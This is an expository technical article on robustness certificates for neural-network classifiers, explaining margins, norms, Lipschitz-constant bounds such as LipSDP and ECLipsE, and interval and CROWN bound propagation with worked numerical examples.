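# Robustness certificates for neural networks and the role of monotone contractive dynamics

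## What a robustness certificate states

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a neural network's input within a stated set can change the output by more than a stated amount. Most work on the subject concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, computes a score for each possible class, and predicts the class with the highest score. For an image classifier, the certificate usually guarantees that every image close enough to a given one receives the same prediction.

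Researchers began to want such proofs after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimisation routine. They succeeded on every image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. They named such inputs adversarial examples. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the same finding to independent work in computer security by Biggio and colleagues, who had studied how an attacker could evade a classifier already in use.

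On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, one small network had a test error of 1.64%. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, changes with a root mean square of 0.058 per pixel were enough to make it misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on those images, because a random change almost never points in one of the harmful directions that exist around every image.

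A tester who tried only random noise would therefore have passed this network. A deliberate attack is a much better test, but it still checks only the inputs it tries, whereas a certificate has to cover the untried ones too. Even if each of 784 pixels can only stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about 10^374 altered images. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers relying on testing alone repeatedly proposed defences, showed that they stopped the known attacks, and then saw them weakened by stronger or merely better-tuned ones.

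### The claim in symbols

Write u for the original input, v for an altered version of it, and y_j(v) for the score of class j at v. If i is the correct class, the margin at v is

m(v) = y_i(v) − max over j ≠ i of y_j(v).

The margin is positive exactly when the network predicts i. The certificate for u at radius ε is a proof that

m(v) > 0 for all v with ‖v − u‖ ≤ ε,

or, equivalently, that the smallest margin in the set is positive. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write this as a separate minimisation for each rival class, so that a ten-digit classifier needs nine positive answers.

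An attack gives an upper bound on the minimum margin, because the margin at any particular v it reaches is at least as large as the minimum. A certificate must prove a lower bound. The margin of a neural network is not a convex function of the input, so a downhill search can stop at a local minimum even when the margin is smaller elsewhere in the set.

A robustness certificate applies to one input and one set of changes to it. A digit shifted sideways by two pixels looks the same to a person, but it usually lies far outside a small set defined pixel by pixel. The certificate also does not show that the prediction is correct. In use, the true class is not available, so i can only be the class that the network predicts. Brau and colleagues point out that when a network confidently misclassifies u, a valid certificate can still guarantee that nearby inputs get the same wrong class.

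When the output is a quantity, such as a steering command, the certificate instead bounds the distance between y(v) and y(u), or gives a range that contains every y(v).

### Distance and radius

The norm ‖v − u‖ measures the size of a change to the input. Most of the literature uses one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Its ball of radius ε, the set of all inputs within distance ε of the original, is a box in which each pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its ball is round. An ℓ2 ball allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them, but not a large change to all.

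ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls of the same radius differ greatly in high dimensions. If each of 784 pixels changes by ε, the ℓ∞ distance is ε, but the ℓ2 distance is √(784ε²) = 28ε. The corners of the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε are therefore at ℓ2 distance 28ε, so an ℓ2 certificate needs radius 28ε to cover the whole ball. Equivalently, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/28. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε, however, covers the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, because no single pixel can change by more than the ℓ2 distance.

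The same factor converts the figures from 2013, so an average change of 0.058 per pixel is an ℓ2 distance of about 1.6. Interpreting a robustness radius requires knowing the norm, the number of pixels and the scale of the pixel values.

### From sensitivity to a radius

The simplest certificate needs two numbers, the margin at u and a bound on the network's sensitivity. A Lipschitz constant L is such a bound:

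‖y(v) − y(u)‖ ≤ L‖v − u‖ for all u and v.

Suppose first that L bounds each score separately, which is what the ℓ∞ norm on the outputs amounts to. If the input moves by at most ε, no score moves by more than Lε. In the worst case the correct score falls by Lε and a rival rises by Lε, so the margin shrinks by at most 2Lε. It stays positive if

ε < m(u)/(2L).

With the ℓ2 norm on both sides, Lε limits the combined movement of all the scores. If the correct score falls by a and the rival rises by b, then a² + b² ≤ (Lε)². The loss of margin, a + b, is greatest when a and b are equal, and it then comes to √2·Lε. The condition becomes

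ε < m(u)/(√2·L).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku et al., 2018) bases a training method on the ℓ2 rule. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the general version for any p-norm, in which the factor is 2^(1−1/p). This equals √2 when p = 2 and approaches 2 as p goes to infinity.

The factors √2 and 2 alone don't show whether the ℓ2 rule is more generous than the ℓ∞ rule, because the two formulas use different constants and their radii measure different sets. For an input of 784 pixels, a network's ℓ∞ constant can be up to 28 times its ℓ2 constant. A large margin alone is not evidence of robustness either, since multiplying every score by ten multiplies both m(u) and L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. The hard part is finding a value of L that is both valid and small.

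### What a failed proof means

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It is complete if it eventually decides every claim, so when it does not certify an input, an adversarial example exists within the radius. A certificate requires soundness, though some methods are sound only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%, over their own random choices. Completeness is desirable, but complete verification is NP-complete for networks built on the ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The known complete methods take time that grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius.

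Practical methods therefore tend to be sound but incomplete. They replace the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to describe, and check the margin there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes soundness to containment, since a margin that is positive everywhere in the larger set is also positive everywhere in the smaller one. If the margin is negative somewhere in the larger set, the check is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that output.

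The sensitivity rule can certify a radius far smaller than the true one. Suppose a network with a single input has margin m(v) = 1 + 5|v|. At u = 0 the margin is 1, and it only grows as v moves away, so the prediction is stable at every radius. But a method that uses only the margin's maximum rate of change, which is 5, must assume that the margin could fall at that rate, so it certifies nothing beyond 1/5. Szegedy and colleagues, who computed the first such sensitivity bounds, noted that small bounds rule out adversarial examples but large ones do not show that any exist.

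Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the method proves robust at radius ε. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a particular attack. True robust accuracy lies between the two, because certified accuracy leaves out robust inputs that the method failed to prove robust, and empirical robust accuracy includes non-robust inputs on which the attack failed.

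Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives an MNIST example in which a slow, tight verifier certified 22% of the images. For the same network, running a faster, looser verifier first and the slow one only on the remaining images raised the figure to 36% and cut the running time from 156 minutes to 72. In principle, the tighter verifier should have certified every image that the looser one did, but it often failed to converge. The upper bound on robust accuracy was 48%, so the robustness of about 12% of the images remained undetermined. A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect a weakness in either the network or the verifier.

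### Networks defined by an equation

In an ordinary feedforward network, the input passes through a fixed sequence of layers. An implicit network has no such sequence. Its hidden state x is the solution of an equation in which x stands on both sides:

x = Φ(Ax + Bu + b), y = Cx + c.

Here A, B and C are matrices of weights, b and c are vectors of constants, and Φ applies an activation function to each component. El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues proposed the general form in *Implicit Deep Learning* (2019). Feedforward networks are a special case in which x is all the hidden layers stacked into one vector and A holds the weights that lead from each layer to the next, so the equation can be solved one layer at a time.

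For example, a single neuron can be defined by x = ReLU(0.5x + u). When u = 1, the solution is x = 2, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Repeated substitution starting from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. This is why implicit networks are also called deep equilibrium models, and why *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) describes them as applying the same layer repeatedly until the result settles.

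It may not settle. If the weight is 2 instead of 0.5, the equation has two solutions for u = −1, x = 0 and x = 1, and none for u = 1. An implicit network is well-posed if its equation has exactly one solution for every input. Otherwise, some inputs have no definite output to certify.

The weight of 0.5 is safe because it makes the substitution a contraction, a map that brings any two states closer together at a guaranteed rate in some norm. The same u cannot have two different solutions, because the substitution would have to leave both unchanged while bringing them closer together. Contraction also limits how much the solution can change when the input changes. Let x and x′ be the solutions for inputs u and v. Then |x′ − x| ≤ 0.5|x′ − x| + |v − u|, and rearranging gives |x′ − x| ≤ 2|v − u|.

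If the neuron has two output scores, y₁ = x and y₂ = 1, then at u = 1 the scores are 2 and 1, and the margin is 1. With L = 2, the rule for separately bounded scores certifies any ε below 1/(2·2) = 0.25. The true radius is 0.5, because the solution is x = 2v for positive v and the margin 2v − 1 reaches zero at v = 0.5. The rule certifies only half the true radius because it allows for a rise in the rival score y₂, which is constant.

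### Two meanings of "monotone"

A larger input also never gives the neuron a smaller state, so solving the equation at inputs 1 − ε and 1 + ε gives the range of x for all inputs between them. The lower input gives x = 2(1 − ε), hence a margin of 1 − 2ε, which is positive for every ε below 0.5. This method finds the whole radius here, while the sensitivity bound found half of it.

In several dimensions, a map F is order-preserving if raising some components of its argument, and lowering none, never lowers a component of the result. This is the sense of "monotone" in the theory of monotone dynamical systems. Convex optimisation uses the same word for something else. There, a monotone operator is a map for which

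(F(x) − F(z))·(x − z) ≥ 0 for all x and z,

so that the change in the result never points against the change in the argument. For functions of one variable the definitions agree. With two variables they already come apart.

Preserving order does not make a map a monotone operator, nor does the converse hold. The swap F(x₁, x₂) = (x₂, x₁) preserves order, since raising either input coordinate raises an output coordinate. But changing the input by (1, −1) changes the output by (−1, 1), and the inner product of these changes is −2, so the swap is not a monotone operator. For the quarter turn F(x₁, x₂) = (−x₂, x₁), the change in output is always perpendicular to the change in input. Their inner product is therefore zero, which makes the turn a monotone operator, but it does not preserve order because raising x₂ lowers the first output coordinate.

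Both notions appear in work on implicit networks, sometimes in a single paper. *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (Winston and Kolter, 2020) uses the operator sense, which guarantees a unique solution and a reliable way to compute it. In such a network, a brighter pixel may still lower a score. *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues, 2021) uses the order sense to bound outputs. Networks with negative weights generally do not preserve order, so the paper separates the increasing and decreasing influences and works with a system twice the size.

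### Choices before the proof

The norm for a certificate should be chosen first, based on the expected disturbance. If every sensor reading may be off by a small amount, the ℓ∞ box describes the disturbance directly. Jafarpour and colleagues warn that ℓ2 measures give overly conservative estimates for large inputs when all the components change at once. The factor of 28 is an example of this effect.

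The radius has an upper limit, whatever the method. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the uniform mid-grey image, so no classifier can be robust at that radius around both a 3 and an 8. A much smaller radius, below the camera's errors, would be easy to certify but of little use. Whether a proof succeeds also depends on the property. It may be possible to prove that the class stays the same even when a narrow range cannot be proved for every score, because the scores can move together without changing their order.

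One can either verify an existing network or train one with the proof in mind. Verification leaves the network unchanged, but Li and colleagues find that on ordinarily trained networks it tends either to run for a long time or to return trivial bounds. Training for certifiability can produce far larger certified radii. Brau and colleagues favour networks whose Lipschitz constant is known by construction, for which certifying a new input takes one evaluation of the network. This construction limits what the network can learn. The benefit of other certified training methods may depend on the verifier. Maleki and Adibi note that a network trained around one kind of bound can score poorly when a different method checks it.

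## Bounding sensitivity with a Lipschitz constant

The margin rule turns a Lipschitz constant L into a certified radius, and doubling L halves the radius. Brau and colleagues point out that every feedforward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite constant, but its value is unknown after ordinary training. Computing it exactly is impractical for all but small networks, so most methods compute an upper bound.

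### Multiplying the layer norms

A feedforward network alternates linear layers with activation functions. Each linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector. If two inputs to the layer differ by d, its outputs differ by Wd, because the constant vector cancels. The size of Wd is at most ‖W‖ times the size of d. For the ℓ2 norm, ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, which is the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector. For the ℓ∞ norm, it is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of W. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

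A change that passes through a function with constant L₁ and then through one with constant L₂ grows by a factor of at most L₂L₁. For a ReLU network with K linear layers this gives

L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

This is the bound that Szegedy and colleagues computed in 2013. It requires one matrix norm per layer and works for any vector norm. Other activation functions contribute their own Lipschitz constants. Earlier work gave a constant of 1 for the sigmoid, a smooth function with outputs between 0 and 1, which Luo and colleagues correct to 1/4. A bound that uses 1 is still valid, but with three sigmoid layers it is 4³ = 64 times larger than one that uses 1/4.

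The product of the layers' norms can be a loose bound because different layers may stretch different directions. One example is W₁ = diag(2, 1/2) and W₂ = diag(1/2, 2), where diag lists the diagonal entries of a matrix whose other entries are zero. Since ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for any c > 0, the factors cancel in each coordinate, and W₂·ReLU(W₁x) equals ReLU(x), which has Lipschitz constant 1. But each matrix has norm 2, in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so the product is 4. A change would grow by a factor of 4 only if both layers doubled it, but the first layer doubles changes in the first coordinate and the second layer doubles changes in the second.

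At the input (1, 0.4) the scores are 1 and 0.4, so the margin is 0.6. With L = 1, the rule for separately bounded scores certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.6/2 = 0.3. That is also the true radius, since lowering the first input by 0.3 and raising the second by 0.3 produces a tie. With L = 4, the certified radius is only 0.075. The overestimate of L compounds with depth. Ten copies of this network in sequence, with a ReLU after each, still compute ReLU(x), but the product of their norms is 4¹⁰, just over a million.

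### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid much of this loss by treating the layers together. Their method, LipSDP, bounds the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant by solving a semidefinite program, which minimises a linear quantity while keeping the eigenvalues of a matrix on one side of zero.

The activation function φ enters only through limits on its slope. For any two different numbers a and b,

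α ≤ (φ(b) − φ(a))/(b − a) ≤ β.

Let p be the change in a neuron's input and q the resulting change in its output. If the activation function's slope stays between α and β, then q lies between αp and βp, or equivalently (q − αp)(βp − q) ≥ 0. For ReLU and tanh, α = 0 and β = 1, which gives the quadratic constraint q(p − q) ≥ 0.

Consider a network with one hidden layer, y = W₂φ(W₁u + b₁) + b₂. If the input changes by d, the inputs to the hidden neurons change by p = W₁d. If their outputs change by q, now a vector, the network's output changes by W₂q. The aim is to prove ‖W₂q‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖² for a small number ρ. LipSDP looks for a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron such that

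‖W₂q‖² − ρ‖d‖² + 2·Σ tᵢqᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≤ 0 for all d and q.

The sum is never negative for changes that the network can produce. Dropping it therefore leaves ‖W₂q‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖², and √ρ is a valid Lipschitz constant. Because p = W₁d, the left side is a quadratic expression in d and q, and its coefficients form a symmetric matrix. With T the diagonal matrix of the weights tᵢ, and a semicolon separating the two rows of blocks, the condition becomes

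[ −ρI , W₁ᵀT ; TW₁ , W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T ] ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Both ρ and T enter linearly, so a solver can find the smallest ρ without getting stuck in a local minimum.

For the two-layer example above, the weights 1/4 and 4 satisfy the inequality with ρ = 1, so LipSDP finds the exact constant. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) shows that a solution exists for every network with one hidden layer by taking T as a multiple of the identity. The choice T = ‖W₂‖²·I gives the product bound, √ρ = ‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖, so minimising over T gives a bound at least as tight.

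In a deeper network, the matrix has a row for every input component and every hidden neuron, so computation time grows quickly. Fazlyab and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer on a nine-core computer with 16 GB of memory. With a separate weight per neuron, 500 neurons took 5 seconds and 3,000 took 735 seconds, about 140 times as long for six times as many neurons. Using a single weight for the whole layer reduced the time for 3,000 neurons to 473 seconds but made the bound less accurate. In the two-layer example, a single weight raises the bound from 1 to 2.125.

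They also split deep networks into short pieces, bounded each piece and multiplied the bounds. This took about 12 minutes for a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each, cut into five-layer pieces. Splitting makes the computation feasible by bringing back the product rule at every join, and this network had 99 joins. The method also covers convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, but only after unrolling them into ordinary layers. A single convolution with 32 filters on a 28-by-28 image then becomes a layer of about 25,000 neurons.

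### A correction to the original method

The third variant in the 2019 paper, LipSDP-Network, also placed constraints on pairs of neurons. The paper presented it as the most accurate of the three, but *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that it is unsound.

The variant assumed that slope limits also apply to the difference between two neurons' changes. Suppose the input of one ReLU neuron rises from −1.5 to 0, so its output stays at 0, while the input and output of a second both rise from 0 to 1. The first input change minus the second is 0.5. Under the assumption, the first output change minus the second would lie between 0 and 0.5, but it is −1.

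Pauli and colleagues also built a network of two tanh neurons that approximates cosine to within 0.09 between −π/2 and π/2. Its Lipschitz constant is about 1, but the matrix inequality with paired neurons would certify any positive number as an upper bound, however small. The corrected theorem requires T to be diagonal with no negative entries, so the variants with one weight per neuron or per layer remain valid. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restates LipSDP in this form. Anyone using code or theorems from the original paper should check which version they have.

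The MNIST results in the 2019 paper show that LipSDP did about as well as its constraints allow, but they leave open how far the true Lipschitz constants lie below its bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues also concluded that the bounds nearly equalled the true constants, because they came close to ‖W_K···W₁‖, the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which they took as a lower limit on the true constant. However, this norm can exceed the true constant. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and has constant 1, but multiplying its two weight matrices gives 2. The norm is instead a lower limit on any LipSDP bound for such activations, because the slope constraints permit every activation to have slope 1, which would make the network linear with ‖W_K···W₁‖ as its constant.

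### Scaling to deeper networks

Most entries of the LipSDP matrix are zero because each layer feeds only the next, and later methods exploit this sparsity. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) presents Chordal-LipSDP, which replaces the large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones without losing accuracy.

ECLipsE (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) processes the network one layer at a time. At each layer it chooses the weights by solving a small semidefinite program that involves only two consecutive weight matrices, then condenses the effect of all the layers so far into a single matrix. Total computation grows linearly with depth, while memory use does not grow with depth, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026). Dividing the matrix inequality this way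 is exact, but the method loses accuracy because it fixes the early weights without regard to most of the later layers.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, extended the method to more activation functions and to bounds that hold only in a chosen region. Their fastest variant replaces each small program with a formula. For the two-layer example, whose true ℓ2 radius at a margin of 0.6 is 0.42, the methods compare as follows:

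| Method | Bound on L | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 4 | 0.11 |
| Formula at each layer | 2.87 | 0.15 |
| LipSDP, one weight per layer | 2.125 | 0.20 |
| LipSDP, one weight per neuron | 1 | 0.42 |

Xu and Sivaranjani tested 13 algorithms on networks with random weights, five inputs and two outputs. The smaller networks had 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 neurons, and each run had a 10-minute limit. LipSDP's run time rose steeply with depth, while the layer-by-layer methods' run time rose linearly. Xu and Sivaranjani call LipSDP's growth exponential, but standard solvers take polynomial time in the size of the matrix, so the term fits the measured run times better than the theory.

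The larger networks had 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons, and the time limit was 60 minutes. LipSDP exceeded the limit on the whole network, so the comparison used a version split into ten-layer pieces and run on three cores. The most accurate ECLipsE-Gen-Local variant took a similar time on one core. Two other methods from 2024 did worse. GLipSDP, whose computation time also grows linearly with depth, failed on every network wider than 60 neurons, and LipDiff returned values above the plain product of norms. The variants that use a formula at each layer took almost no time at any size, and their bounds were still tighter than those of split LipSDP with one weight per layer.

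In one network of 40 layers with 100 neurons each, the most accurate variant gave a bound more than 10 million times smaller than the one from split LipSDP with one weight per neuron. Much of that difference probably arises because the smaller bound covers only a ball of radius 1, in which the output hardly changed, while the LipSDP bound covers all inputs. A test with random weights and five inputs is also a poor guide to trained image classifiers.

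### Global and local constants

A global Lipschitz constant holds for every pair of inputs, while a local one holds only for pairs within a stated region, such as the ball of radius ε around one image. For example, the slope of a single tanh neuron peaks at 1 when its input is zero, so its global constant is 1. For inputs between 2.5 and 3.5, the slope never exceeds 0.027, so the local constant is about 38 times smaller.

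ECLipsE-Gen-Local uses this effect at every neuron. It first computes a Lipschitz bound from the network's input to the neuron. Multiplying this bound by ε gives a limit on how far the neuron's input can move from its value at the centre of the ball. The resulting range narrows the slope limits α and β, which tighten the calculation for the next layer. A ReLU neuron whose input stays positive throughout the ball has slope exactly 1, and one whose input stays negative has slope 0. If every neuron in a layer falls into one of these two cases, the layer is linear within the ball and the algorithm merges it with the next.

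Xu and Sivaranjani applied the method to a random network of 30 layers with 128 neurons each. The product of norms was about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the size of the gradient at the chosen input was 0.0015. The size of the gradient at any point in a region is a lower bound on the local constant there, and the two more accurate variants dropped almost to this value as the ball around the input shrank. These bounds are therefore close to the true local constant when the ball is small enough. As the ball grows, the local constant approaches the global constant, and the extra computation gains little.

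If a local Lipschitz constant L holds only within distance ε of u, the margin rule cannot certify anything beyond ε, so the certified ℓ2 radius is the smaller of ε and m(u)/(√2·L). Increasing ε raises this cap but also tends to increase L, so one tries several values of ε and keeps the largest certified radius.

The benefit was smaller on a trained network than on random ones. Xu and Sivaranjani trained an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, penalizing large gradients. The classifier's product bound was 236, so an image with a margin of 10 would have a certified radius of 0.03. Over 20 test points, local constants raised the average certified radius by a factor of 6.14. The sample is small, and the comparison does not show how much of the gain a tighter global bound alone would have achieved.

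### Changing the norm

LipSDP and the ECLipsE methods bound the ℓ2 constant, but many certificates concern the ℓ∞ box. Fazlyab and colleagues convert an ℓ2 constant L into a valid ℓ∞ constant by multiplying it by √n, where n is the number of input components. For an MNIST image, this factor is 28.

The converted bound may be far too large. Suppose one score is twice the value of a single pixel, and another is the sum of all 784 pixels divided by 28. The first has a constant of 2 in both norms. The second has an ℓ2 constant of 1, but raising every pixel by ε raises the score by 28ε, so its ℓ∞ constant is 28. The second score is therefore half as sensitive as the first in ℓ2 but 14 times as sensitive in ℓ∞. Conversion multiplies each ℓ2 constant by 28, which gives the exact ℓ∞ constant for the second score but gives 56 for the first, whose true constant is 2.

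An ℓ2 bound alone therefore cannot show which of two networks is more robust to small changes in every pixel. The product of the layers' ℓ∞ norms also gives a bound, which is often loose but avoids the factor √n that comes from converting the ℓ2 bound. Both are valid upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞, so the certificate can use the smaller one.

### The cost of the exact constant

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as Xue and colleagues note. In a ReLU network, each neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0, and the network is linear in any region where the on–off pattern is fixed. Each pattern gives a matrix, and the exact ℓ2 constant is the largest norm of these matrices over the patterns that occur. With 100 hidden neurons there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 10³⁰, and finding out which of them occur is part of the problem.

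*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) classes all the known exact methods, including mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound search, as exponential-time algorithms. They avoid examining every pattern separately but can still take exponential time in the worst case.

Some estimates of the Lipschitz constant take less computation but are not certificates. Taking the largest gradient over many sampled inputs gives only a lower bound, because a steeper point may lie between the samples. SeqLip, a method from 2018, searches greedily for the worst activation slopes, and Fazlyab and colleagues warn that its result may fall below the true constant. Using such an estimate in the margin rule could certify an input that has an adversarial example within the stated radius.

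### When to choose this method

A global bound is most useful when many inputs need certificates quickly. The slow computation happens once, before the network goes into use, and each new input then needs only the scores that the network computes anyway, plus one subtraction and one division. The bound also covers inputs not yet collected. It can also help analyze the stability of a feedback loop, where the controller's Lipschitz constant limits how strongly it amplifies a disturbance.

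L does not depend on the input, so it has to allow for the network's steepest behaviour anywhere, including regions that contain no realistic images. One steep region therefore reduces the certified radius at every input. A local bound partly avoids this problem but needs a new computation for each input. Certifying 10,000 test images takes 10,000 runs, which is practical with the formula-based variant and much less so with a semidefinite program at every layer.

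A better estimate also cannot make a network robust if its decision boundary passes close to the data. Brau and colleagues stress that ordinary training does not move the boundary away, which is the reason to build layers with constant 1 from the start. Training against attacks helps somewhat. Fazlyab and colleagues found lower Lipschitz bounds for networks trained this way on MNIST, but increasing the training radius lowered accuracy as well as the bounds.

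For a trained network, the product of norms is worth computing first because it takes almost no time and may certify the required radius. If it does not, a layer-by-layer method or LipSDP may. If these fail only for particular inputs, the next step is a method that accounts for each input's position.

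## Propagating input ranges layer by layer

A Lipschitz bound limits how far the output can move, whatever the direction of the input change. Interval bound propagation instead starts from the ℓ∞ box of permitted inputs around a given input, computes lower and upper limits for every neuron in the first layer, uses these to compute limits for the second layer, and continues to the output. If the lower limit on the margin is positive, the network assigns every input in the box the same class.

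### The interval rule

Suppose each component of a layer's input x lies between the matching components of l and h, and the layer computes z = Wx + b. Let W⁺ be W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ be W with its positive entries set to zero. Then z lies between

W⁺l + W⁻h + b and W⁺h + W⁻l + b.

The weighted sum z is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, then 2x₁ − 3x₂ lies between 2·0 − 3·1 = −3 and 2·1 − 3·0 = 2. These limits are exact for a single layer because the inputs in a box can all take their extreme values at the same time.

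To propagate a range through an increasing activation function φ, a verifier only has to evaluate φ at the two endpoints. If z lies between l and h, then φ(z) lies between φ(l) and φ(h). This covers ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. The endpoints are not enough for a function that changes direction. For example, sin z is 0 at both ends of the range from 0 to π but reaches 1 in the middle. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75, so a verifier has to check whether the range contains that point.

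An affine layer with negative weights does not preserve order, so the rule pairs each negative weight with the opposite end of the input range. As a result, widening the input box never narrows the output box. In *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks*, Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2022) call a pair of limits with this property an inclusion function if it also gives the exact output when the input box is a single point. They prove that the tightest inclusion function gives an output box no wider than the local ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant times the width of the input box.

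Layer-by-layer propagation does not always give the tightest box, but its bounds are never looser than those from multiplying the layers' ℓ∞ norms, because an affine layer widens the largest range by at most a factor of ‖W‖∞ and ReLU never widens a range. Its bounds can also be much tighter. In the two-layer diagonal example, the product of norms certified a radius of only 0.075 at the input (1, 0.4). Interval propagation gives a lower bound of 1 − ε on the correct score and an upper bound of 0.4 + ε on its rival, so it certifies every radius below the true value of 0.3.

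The whole computation takes about as much work as evaluating the network twice. Bounding the margin between the correct class and a rival class directly is tighter than bounding their two scores separately, and adds almost no computation. The margin's weights are the correct class's row of the last weight matrix minus the rival's row.

### When two neurons share an input

For x between −0.5 and 0.5, both neurons in f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 2) are active, so f(x) = (x + 1) − (x + 2) = −1. Interval propagation gives [0.5, 1.5] for ReLU(x + 1) and [1.5, 2.5] for ReLU(x + 2), and subtracting these ranges gives [−2, 0]. This range is too wide because interval propagation doesn't track that both neurons receive the same x. Reaching −2 would require x = −0.5 in the first neuron and x = 0.5 in the second. If the margin were f(x) + 1.5, it would always be 0.5, but the lower bound from interval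 propagation would be −0.5, so the certificate would fail.

The precision lost by interval propagation can be calculated exactly when every neuron stays active over the input range. The network is then affine, and its output can change by up to |W_K···W₁| times the vector of permitted input changes, where the bars denote the absolute value of each entry. Interval propagation gives a bound of |W_K|···|W₁| times the same vector. The two bounds agree only when contributions that reach an output along different paths never cancel.

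Depth can compound this loss. Suppose each layer maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂)/√2, with biases large enough to keep every neuron active. Two such layers return the original point plus a constant shift, but the interval widths double. After 20 layers, the network still only shifts its input, while the computed ranges are 1,024 times too wide.

Rewriting the network does not always help, because no ReLU network that computes |x| has exact interval limits on every range of x. Suppose one did, and take the range from −s to t, with 0 < s < t. On this range, |x| reaches its maximum, t, only at x = t. The output's upper limit combines the upper limits of neurons with positive weights and the lower limits of neurons with negative weights, so it can equal t only if each of these limits is the neuron's actual value at x = t. The value of a neuron with a positive weight is therefore at least as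 large at t as at −s. The same argument on the range from −t to s shows that its value is at least as large at −t as at s. Letting s approach t shows that its values at t and −t are equal. The same holds for neurons with negative weights, with the inequalities reversed.

Repeating the argument back through the layers shows that such a network would need a first-layer neuron, ReLU(wx + b), that varies with x but has equal positive values at t and −t over a range of t. Equal positive values require w = 0, which makes the neuron constant, so no such network exists. Splitting the range at zero avoids this problem, because interval propagation then gives exact limits for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on each side.

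### Replacing each neuron with two lines

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduces CROWN, a method that avoids much of this loss by expressing the bounds as linear functions of the network's input. CROWN encloses each activation function between two straight lines over the range of its possible inputs.

For a ReLU neuron with input z between l and h, there are three cases. If l ≥ 0 the output is z, and if h ≤ 0 it is 0, so a single line is exact in both. If l < 0 < h the sign is undecided, and the output satisfies

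αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph over the range. A common choice for the lower line is α = 1 when h exceeds −l and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, required both lines to have the same slope. Zhang and colleagues report certified radii up to 26% larger when the slopes may differ.

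The method also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh, whose graph curves upward for negative inputs and downward for positive ones. The upper line is therefore a chord when the range is negative and a tangent when it is positive. If the range includes both signs, the upper line starts on the curve at the left end of the range and is tangent to it further right.

CROWN then works backwards from the output. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To get a lower bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is a linear function of that layer's inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Substituting these sums and repeating the step eventually gives

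m(v) ≥ a·v + d for every v in the permitted set,

where a is a vector and d a number. Over a ball of radius ε around u, the right side is at least a·u + d − ε‖a‖. The size of a here is the sum of its absolute values for an ℓ∞ ball and its ordinary length for an ℓ2 ball, so the same substitution serves both norms.

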